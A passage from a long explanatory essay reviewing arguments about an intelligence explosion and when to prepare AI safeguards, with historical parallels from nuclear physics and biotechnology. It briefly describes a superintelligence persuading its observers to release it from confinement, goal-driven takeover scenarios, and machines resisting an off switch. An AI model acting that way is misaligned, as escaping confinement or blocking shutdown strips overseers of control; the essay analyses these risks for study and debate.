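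Chalmers has two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate design should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers reply that an emulated brain would lack consciousness or understanding. Chalmers sets this objection aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, since a system that behaves superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. He gives more weight to the possibility that some non-physical process helps to run the brain and cannot be copied, though he sees little evidence for one.

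The second premise depends on whether people first build AI by a method that is easy to extend. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that doing it better does not create greater intelligence. Emulating a brain more accurately would not make it cleverer either, but programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved. The premise fails if human intelligence is at or near a peak of possible intelligence, which Chalmers thinks would be a surprising coincidence.

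The third premise is Good's argument, in which Chalmers identifies an unstated assumption. The assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 48 generations the machines are nearly a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never gets much above 21%.

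Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence, which partly answers Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions. The argument requires some ability that helps create systems with more of the same ability, and programming is a candidate. The explosion would then matter to people only if other abilities increased along with that one. A machine that kept getting better at programming might not get better at science or at making peace, and Chalmers treats this as an open question.

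He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might decide not to build its successor. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent such research, they agreed that it would not, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. Vinge had predicted the same.

### Why safeguards had to come first

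Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He still wanted people to think about safeguards, because most of those he could think of work only at the beginning.

Chalmers suggests developing and studying the first systems inside a simulated world before giving them access to the real one. A superintelligence would get out, because observers must receive some information from it, and it could work out what to say to persuade them to release it. An early system might not be able to do this, so confinement is useful for a while if people have it ready in time.

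If each system builds the next, the values of the first may shape everything later, including the values of a superintelligence that no one can correct. Chalmers points out that such a machine could be disastrous without being hostile. If it valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. He also proposes giving early systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that researchers can examine each generation before allowing another.

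David Hume held that a perfectly rational being could have any values, while Immanuel Kant thought that full rationality brings morality with it. If Kant was right and intelligence correlates with rationality, superintelligent machines might be good without anybody's help, and preparing their values would matter less. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but is not certain.

He warned that competition might lead people to ignore all such constraints, and they have ignored several. For example, he advised keeping information about humans away from early systems, because the systems could use it to manipulate people, but companies have since trained their systems on enormous quantities of human writing. A safeguard that is ready early may still go unused, so preparation has to include some way of getting people to adopt it.

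### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the disagreement into a question that evidence could answer: if a system invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, how large is the return?

He explains the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006,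 the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this in advance, so he pulled the control rod out a few inches at a time and shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. An experimenter who kept adding uranium to see what happened could have caused a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky sketches three possibilities for AI, each with an argument behind it.

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI's investment in itself soon stops paying.
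- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** The world economy is already full of clever agents reinvesting what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AI would raise the growth rate gradually, perhaps until the economy doubled every year or even every month. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with little delay).** Evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans. Humans also never had the chance to reinvest their discoveries in faster or larger brains, as an AI could.

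Yudkowsky favours the third, but admits that his summary of human evolution is "incredibly oversimplified", and he presents the size of the return as an open problem. He hopes research can show in advance whether AI will go critical, but thinks predicting when is probably impossible. Economists have since tried to measure a related quantity, the returns to research effort.

The reactor is a good argument for trying to understand a process before starting it. Fermi had a theory of neutrons, but the institute was far from being able to follow its own advice because nobody had a theory of intelligence.

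### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that machines may approach human intelligence but denies that anyone has shown that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond the human level. In a 2022 version of his paper, he called this assumption "scientifically implausible". In the published version, he makes the more defensible claim that it is "undersupported".

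Thorstad points out that the only evidence Chalmers gives for the proportionality thesis is a remark about Alan Turing. Chalmers wrote that the relatively small difference between Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are sound. Trends that hold for a while often stop, and Thorstad mentions a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

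Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. In computer chips, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

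The figures for chips support his conclusion less well than they seem to. Capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the period, so an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity means each doubling needed about 15% more research than the one before. If AI systems did the research and each doubling of capacity allowed twice as many of them to run, the workforce would double each time while the research needed grew by only 15%. Progress would then speed up despite diminishing returns. As in Yudkowsky's example of computers that design faster computers, the outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the amount of research needed. This calculation leaves out factories and physical limits, and it concerns chips, so it does not show that AI software would behave the same way.

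Thorstad can answer that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other tests. If doubling the hardware adds only a little research ability, the workforce may not keep up. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had noticed that an argument for explosive growth can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one. The more useful measure for this dispute is how much AI research a system can do.

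The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time become instantaneous and the rest take as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Mining, construction and power generation will not become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong objection to runaway growth, though not to a tenfold speed-up.

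Thorstad commends attempts to argue that AI is dangerous without relying on an intelligence explosion, but he thinks these arguments make early action harder to justify. If powerful AI is distant, safety work based on today's technology may be irrelevant by then, just as methods for the rule-based expert systems of the past would be irrelevant to neural networks. Later generations will also know more and have more money to spend. Hanson made the same objection, which is strongest against detailed technical designs. It holds only if the danger is far off, or at least approaches slowly enough for a later generation to notice and respond.

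## Is it too far off to matter? The dispute of 2014 to 2019

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought Good's argument to a general audience. Bostrom sided with Hume on values, holding that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recounts two of his simplified scenarios. In one, a machine whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture, turns the Solar System into computing equipment, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. In the other, a factory machine whose goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth into paperclips and then starts on the rest of the universe. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, Bostrom compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb" and said we have little idea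 when it will go off.

Much of the criticism of Bostrom was about dates, although he did not claim that an intelligence explosion would happen soon. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, quote his statement that the argument does not require people to be "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes a survey of the most cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs at some point this century but thought it very difficult to say when.

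### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had worked on AI at Stanford and Google and was then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives a fuller version of his remark about Mars, which is usually quoted as a joke about how distant the problem is. Ng allowed that Mars might one day be crowded and polluted, with people dying there, but he did not work on the problem because nobody today could do anything productive about it. AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but "I don't know how to productively work on that". He was therefore disputing premise 5, that something useful can be done now, as much as premise 4. Hanson made the same point with his comparison to a warning about nuclear weapons in 1500.

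Ng had a technical reason for thinking the danger was distant. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, and they still translated much worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. If so, safeguards designed for the programs of the day might not work on human-level AI.

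Ng also argues in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when AI was about to displace workers. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he made the same contrast at a conference.

But Ng also writes that he and his colleagues hope for a breakthrough in other kinds of machine learning, and that "none of us can predict when there will be one". If he cannot predict the next breakthrough, he has little basis for saying that superhuman AI is centuries away. This does not refute his doubt that people can work productively on the problem, because they may be unable to do anything useful about a near danger either. He did not change his mind when AI improved. OODA Loop's *Andrew Ng* introduces an interview from after ChatGPT came out, in which he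 calls warnings of extinction overblown.

Stuart Russell objected that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This explains why the danger is less absurd than Ng made it sound, but it does not show what the equivalent of an air supply would be for AI.

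Russell did propose a research problem that people could work on at the time, which Ng had said he could not find. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's 2019 book explains the proposal. Designers would have a machine treat people's commands as evidence about what they want, which it can only estimate, instead of giving it a fixed objective. If such a machine began turning its owner's dog into paperclips and the owner lunged for the off switch, the machine would take the lunge as evidence that it was doing the wrong thing and let the owner switch it off. The method has a serious gap, because the machine must start with some range of guesses about what people might want and can never learn the truth if it lies outside that range. Russell conceded that no working system solved this.

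### What the senior researchers expected

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with data. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI wrote on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows in March 2016. Fellows are honoured for major contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The AAAI gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.

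In September Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review*. According to the subtitle, few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat to humanity. He treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) gives his reasoning more fully. Etzioni's institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam (for pupils of about 13 or 14). Thousands of teams entered, and none scored above 60%. He thought malevolent AI was reasonable to consider over 50 or 100 years, but not urgent.

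The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni's reasoning would also wrongly imply that neither Russell nor Bostrom thought superintelligence was dangerous, because Russell had answered Etzioni's question with "more than 25 years" and Bostrom thought the dates in his own surveys gave too little weight to late arrival.

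Dafoe and Russell were right that predicting when superintelligence will arrive is different from judging how risky it is. They were less careful in adding that Etzioni's headline could equally have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, since the experts who chose a date were not necessarily certain it would arrive. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not explain why he had left out the question about risk.

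Another weakness of the survey is that each Fellow could choose only one period. Somebody who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 70% chance of it later would have chosen "more than 25 years", and the results would have left out the 30% chance that planners need to know about. In 2019, a program from Etzioni's own institute correctly answered more than 90% of the eighth-grade exam questions that had no diagrams.

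### Trust in institutions

Steven Pinker's optimism did not depend on how far off advanced AI was. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he argues that norms, laws and institutions keep technology under control, and that people who predict disaster overlook them. His main evidence concerns surveillance. Free speech has not declined as communications improved, which it should have done if better technology caused repression. States jailed and guillotined Enlightenment thinkers when people wrote with quills, and the most technologically advanced countries now score highest for democracy.

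Pinker calls the disaster scenarios about AI "self-refuting". He thinks that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would not give it control of the universe without testing it, and that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would not cause havoc by misunderstanding a request.

Russell answered that a safety culture consists of people who point out how things might fail and find ways to prevent it, so its existence is no reason for them to keep quiet. He added that the same culture had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. Pinker could reply that engineers do this in their ordinary work and do not need to begin decades early. That is true of products that fail on a small scale before people rely on them widely, but it is less reassuring about a machine that people might not be able to correct after the first serious failure.

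Pinker's point about stupidity conflicts with his own remark that being smart "is not the same as wanting something". He means that a superintelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, but it need not want to spare anyone either, which was Bostrom's point. Such a machine could understand that its plan would hurt people and carry it out anyway, because nobody had made their welfare part of its goal. Pinker has a better argument in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, where he says that a machine obsessed with paperclips would be "artificially stupid" and that no sophisticated society would put it in charge. This makes the crudest scenarios unlikely, but it does little to rule out harm from a goal that looks sensible and is slightly wrong, like the bottle target set by Wiener's factory owner.

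*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, describes AI in a typical North American city up to 2030. Its seventeen-member panel, which included Etzioni, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Supporters of early preparation should take seriously the panel's argument that if society approached AI mainly with fear, the resulting mistakes could slow it down or drive it underground, and so impede work on making it safe.

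The panel then added that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible", and gave no reason. Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. In an article reprinted in gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, he agrees that there was no imminent threat but rejects the implication that there was no long-term risk. A study of the next fourteen years could not have ruled out long-term risk. The panel also misjudged part of that period, since it wrote that every application of AI needed years of specialised research, and general-purpose systems arrived well before 2030.

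### Worrying at the right time

Russell's main reply was that the right time to start worrying about a serious problem depends on both when it will occur and how long it will take to prepare a solution and put it in place. Knowing that an asteroid is due in 2069, for example, is not enough to decide when to begin.

The asteroid comparison is misleading in some respects. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, so everybody would know the date of impact and could agree that the danger was real. Engineers can also test the remedy on a harmless asteroid, as NASA did in 2022 when it crashed a spacecraft into one and changed its orbit. But nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive, and safeguards can't be tested on a machine that does not exist yet. The comparison therefore supports the claim that lead time matters, but not the claim that work done now will be useful. It also leaves out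 that people are building the machine and could decide to build it more slowly.

Russell's other comparison is closer to the case of AI. Suppose an alien civilisation sends a message announcing that it will reach the Earth in 30 to 50 years. Nobody knows exactly when the aliens will arrive, what they want or what would work against them, but people would still start thinking about it at once. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky retold the story with a landing in thirty years and a spaceship already visible through telescopes. He added a useful test for anyone who proposes to do nothing yet, which is whether they can produce a schedule of what to do later and when to start each part. Someone who can't is probably just procrastinating. But even in this story the arrival is certain, and Ng and Etzioni doubted that about AI.

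*Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, quotes Russell as asking only for a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility", not for proof. That standard is too low to be much use in deciding how to spend money, because a great many disasters meet it. The case for starting early is stronger when it uses ordinary probabilities.

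### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards take 15 years to develop and put in place, and that superhuman AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. If the median arrival time is *m* years, the chance that it arrives within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). People who start now will be unready if it arrives within 15 years, while those who start in ten years will be unready if it arrives within 25.

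| Median arrival | Chance each year | Unready if work starts now | Unready if work starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7% | 65% | 82% |
| 40 years | 1.7% | 23% | 35% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 10% | 16% |

With a median of 40 years, waiting a decade raises the chance of being caught unready by 12 percentage points. Someone who thinks the median is 100 years and starts at once still has a 10% chance of being caught unready, because the event could come long before the median. If a planner roughly assumes that the 6 Fellows out of 80 in Etzioni's survey amount to a 7.5% chance within 25 years, then the chance of being unready after waiting ten years to start is also 7.5%.

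An early start helps in every row of the table, which supports the weak reading of independence from the timeline, that some preparation is worthwhile whatever the date. The table does not support the strong reading, that the right projects are the same whatever the date. With a median of 10 years, people will probably be unready even if they start now, so they should look for something quicker. A cruder safeguard that took only 5 years would reduce the chance of being caught unready from 65% to 29%. With a median of 100 years, it would reduce the chance from 10% to 3%, which may not justify a worse safeguard. At the extremes, with a median of 2 years or 1,000 years, starting now rather than in ten years makes a difference of less than one percentage point.

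The calculation leaves out what people will learn in the meantime. If ten years of general progress in AI cut the work from 15 years to 5, people who waited those ten years would finish at the same time as those who started at once, with less work. If it cut the work to 10 years, they would finish five years later, and with a median of 40 years their chance of being unready would be 29%, against 23%. Hanson might well accept the higher risk in return for the saved effort. Early work may also be misdirected, and Ord has written about when each kind of work is best done.

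The calculation also treats readiness as all or nothing. In practice, a half-finished safeguard might prevent some of the damage, which would strengthen the case for starting early, or it might give people false confidence, which would weaken that case.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to about how much effort the problem deserved. Slate Star Codex quotes a summary from Russell's book in which both sceptics and believers want "a couple of bright people" to start on preliminary work, without anyone panicking or banning AI research, and differ only in which point they put first. By the time the book came out, many more people than that wanted to work on the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, about 300 research groups had applied by March 2015 for grants, partly funded by Elon Musk, to study how to keep AI beneficial.

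### Whether anyone will sound the alarm

If the chance is the same every year, there is also never any warning. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty rolls just before the 1 comes up. Many people who wanted to postpone work on AI safety were counting on a sign that it was time to begin, but Yudkowsky argued that there would be no such sign.

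Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was making them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that fear of looking foolish holds people back more than doubt about the fire does. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it works because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicts that nothing short of a working artificial general intelligence will have this effect.

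Yudkowsky's first reason is that even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky argues that people say "fifty years" when they do not yet see how to do something, which feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. People outside the leading project know even less. Researchers also tend to judge the difficulty by this year's tools, even though tools can improve quickly. He estimated that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything that the whole field of neural networks could do five years earlier.

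He also describes a conference at which a panel of eminent researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, he received two hesitant answers. One was a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50% or 60%, and within months one scored about 70%.

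Yudkowsky's last piece of evidence is a survey of 352 researchers. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave an even chance of it within 44 years. A random subset were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same question, and they answered 121 years. Yudkowsky thinks the researchers were making the numbers up. A commenter suggests that the second group wanted to be consistent with the dates they had already given for particular jobs, each harder than the last. On either explanation, small changes in the question changed the answer by 77 years, so a planner should not rely on Etzioni's 25-year boundary.

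Yudkowsky chose inventions that surprised people and did not count those that arrived roughly when experts expected. His cases therefore show only that a clear warning may never come.

The researcher Katja Grace (2021) answered him in *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepts that people hide their fear in company, but doubts that alarms stop them from doing so. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks real alarms get people out of buildings for other reasons. They wake people, the noise is unbearable, and in a school or dormitory someone in authority insists that everyone leave.

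Grace adds that people have acted on several dangers, including damage to the ozone layer, without any single moment of agreement. Evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and it becomes easier for others to follow. This fits Selman's recollection that AI researchers became more worried once machine perception started to work. Unlike Yudkowsky, Grace therefore advises people whose honest best guess is that nothing needs doing yet not to rush into action just because no alarm will ring. She advises them to follow the evidence and correct for the general tendency to look calm.

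Her examples show that people can respond without an alarm, but not that they respond in time, and she admits that the usual process is not obviously up to the challenge. Yudkowsky's prediction has held up fairly well so far. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs, such as winning at Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI systems have now managed all of them, and no general agreement followed. Yudkowsky imagined that sceptics in the final years would point out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and forecasters still disagree by decades.

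Grace's most useful observation is that people build fire alarms before there is a fire. They can then decide, without looking frightened, how much smoke should set one off and what everybody must do when it sounds. People could do the same for AI. Etzioni later proposed similar "canaries", achievements that would show human-level AI was getting closer, and he expected ample time afterwards to design off-switches. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the objection that if the time is not ample, people should start worrying a lot sooner. If safeguards take 15 years, as in the illustration above, a canary that gave ten years' notice would come five years too late.

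## Earlier cases of preparing before the science was complete

Both sides of the dispute cite dangers that scientists tried to contain before they knew whether the dangers were real. The nuclear chain reaction proved possible, a nuclear explosion that would ignite the atmosphere proved impossible, and genetically altered bacteria proved much less dangerous than their makers had feared. Nobody yet knows whether bacteria built from mirror-image molecules would be dangerous.

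### Szilard's secret

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". According to the historian Richard Rhodes, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way to do it the next day while crossing a London street. If a neutron could make a nucleus give off two neutrons, and each of those did the same to another nucleus, the reaction would multiply. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, uses the story to argue against researchers who think superhuman AI is centuries away. He writes that an authority may call something impossible only hours before someone thinks of a way to do it.

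Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction within hours of reading Rutherford's remark dismissing atomic power, but he knew of no element that would sustain one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, Fermi's reactor ran in 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nearly twelve years after Rutherford's remark.

A more serious objection is that Russell picked a famous success. People remember Szilard because he was right, and they have forgotten most of the inventors whom experts correctly dismissed. A fair test would count all the confident dismissals and see how many soon proved wrong. Russell doesn't attempt this, and he concedes that the story proves nothing about AI. One example is enough to show that an expert's "never" doesn't guarantee time to prepare, but not to show how often such predictions are wrong, which a planner would want to know.

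Szilard's next steps are more useful here because he was preparing for something he could not confirm. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs them from letters and interviews. Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected most people to consider action "premature" until it was too late. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and believed secrecy had no place in science. They were right about the chain reaction, since none of the mechanisms he was then considering would have worked.

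News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi to keep the work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a splitting uranium nucleus probably released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that both of them wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Yudkowsky draws the same contrast between an accountant and an engineer planning for the same toll bridge.

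By mid-March the New York group and a group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot had each found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to delay his paper, and he agreed. Szilard's circle then proposed a plan to the French. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would hold them back, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington and Niels Bohr, though Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible and that secrecy would work.

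Joliot refused to keep his team's results secret. He believed in open science, and he expected nuclear power long before any weapon. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money for developing it. He also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia physics department. A news release that wrongly gave an American group priority for the main result also made secrecy look pointless. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and warned their governments, and both countries began official research.

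Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite. Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked him to comply. German physicists made their own measurement later that year, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

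In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium without noticing what it could lead to. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a committee to vet papers on uranium before journals printed them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, and the government had no part in it. The burden on authors was modest. They waited for credit, and one graduate student held back a thesis already in proof. The physicist Leo Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists whom the delay would hurt.

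Some of this supports Hanson's view that early warnings are hard to use. Nobody could have withheld the carbon measurement in 1935, because nobody had made it or knew that it would matter. But the 1939 plan was largely the one Szilard had worked out four years earlier, using almost no resources, and he was ready to press it within weeks of hearing about fission.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

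In 1942, when American physicists were beginning to design a bomb, Edward Teller asked whether its heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to set off the surrounding air, it would spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes one alarmed remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought from the start that this could not happen. In a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, he credits Emil Konopinski with settling the question.

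Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in report LA-602 in 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. They compared the rates at which hot air gains and loses energy. It gains energy when nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse, and loses energy when its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around it. The burning can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it.

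Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei fuse whenever they touch. This gives each nucleus a target area of about two barns (a barn is a tiny unit of area used in nuclear physics). The largest target area that experimenters had found when firing neutrons at nitrogen was about an eighth of a barn. Even with this exaggeration, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

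The margin narrowed as the air grew hotter. At just over 10 million electronvolts, or about 116 billion degrees, the air would lose only about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained, which the physicists called disquieting. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature. By their figures, this would take about 1.5 million kilograms of nuclear fuel, even if all of it burned and all the energy went into the air. At most 1% of the energy would be available to heat the air. The Nagasaki bomb burned about one kilogram. Light escaping a larger fireball would also take energy from the electrons, cooling the air further.

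Theory was good enough here because the physicists needed only an upper limit on the rate of fusion. The size of a nucleus limited how often fusion could happen, well-understood physics gave the radiation losses, and the energy of the bomb limited the temperature. A test would have been useless because a bad result would have ended the world. The work took up some of a few physicists' time.

A calculation of this kind can still fail if it leaves something out. In 1954 American weapon designers assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It took part in the reaction, and the bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million or so. The LA-602 argument had more room for error, but LA-602 still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental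 support. The people who judged the risk were also building the bomb, and they worked in secret.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack called him to object, and Berg put the experiment off. There was hardly any evidence on whether the altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory, survive in people and spread cancer.

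In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. Researchers everywhere appear to have observed the pause. The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions matched to the estimated danger, including sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to live outside them. They ruled out a few experiments.

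The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They were binding only on research that the NIH paid for, though other agencies and most companies followed them. The guidelines required such strict containment that in 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene took its experiment to a British military laboratory, where it cloned rat insulin by mistake. Genentech, a new company, built the human gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover, and cloned it first.

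Meanwhile, NIH scientists tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice, which rarely if ever became infected. Other work suggested that the standard laboratory strain was too weak to become an epidemic pathogen. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. No known outbreak has come from this research.

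James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the pause as a mistake. In hindsight much of the caution was unnecessary, but that does not make it unreasonable in 1974, when nobody had done the experiments with mice. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. The stricter rules lasted longer and were probably a greater burden. The total burden was limited because the biologists had graded the precautions by risk and the NIH was willing to loosen them. The biologists could also study the danger on a small scale without running the risk that worried them.

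### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Evolution moves in small steps and could not make this change, so mirror bacteria will exist only if somebody builds them.

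Scientists first warned against creating mirror life in 1992, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation still gave nearly $4 million to two university projects aimed at building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

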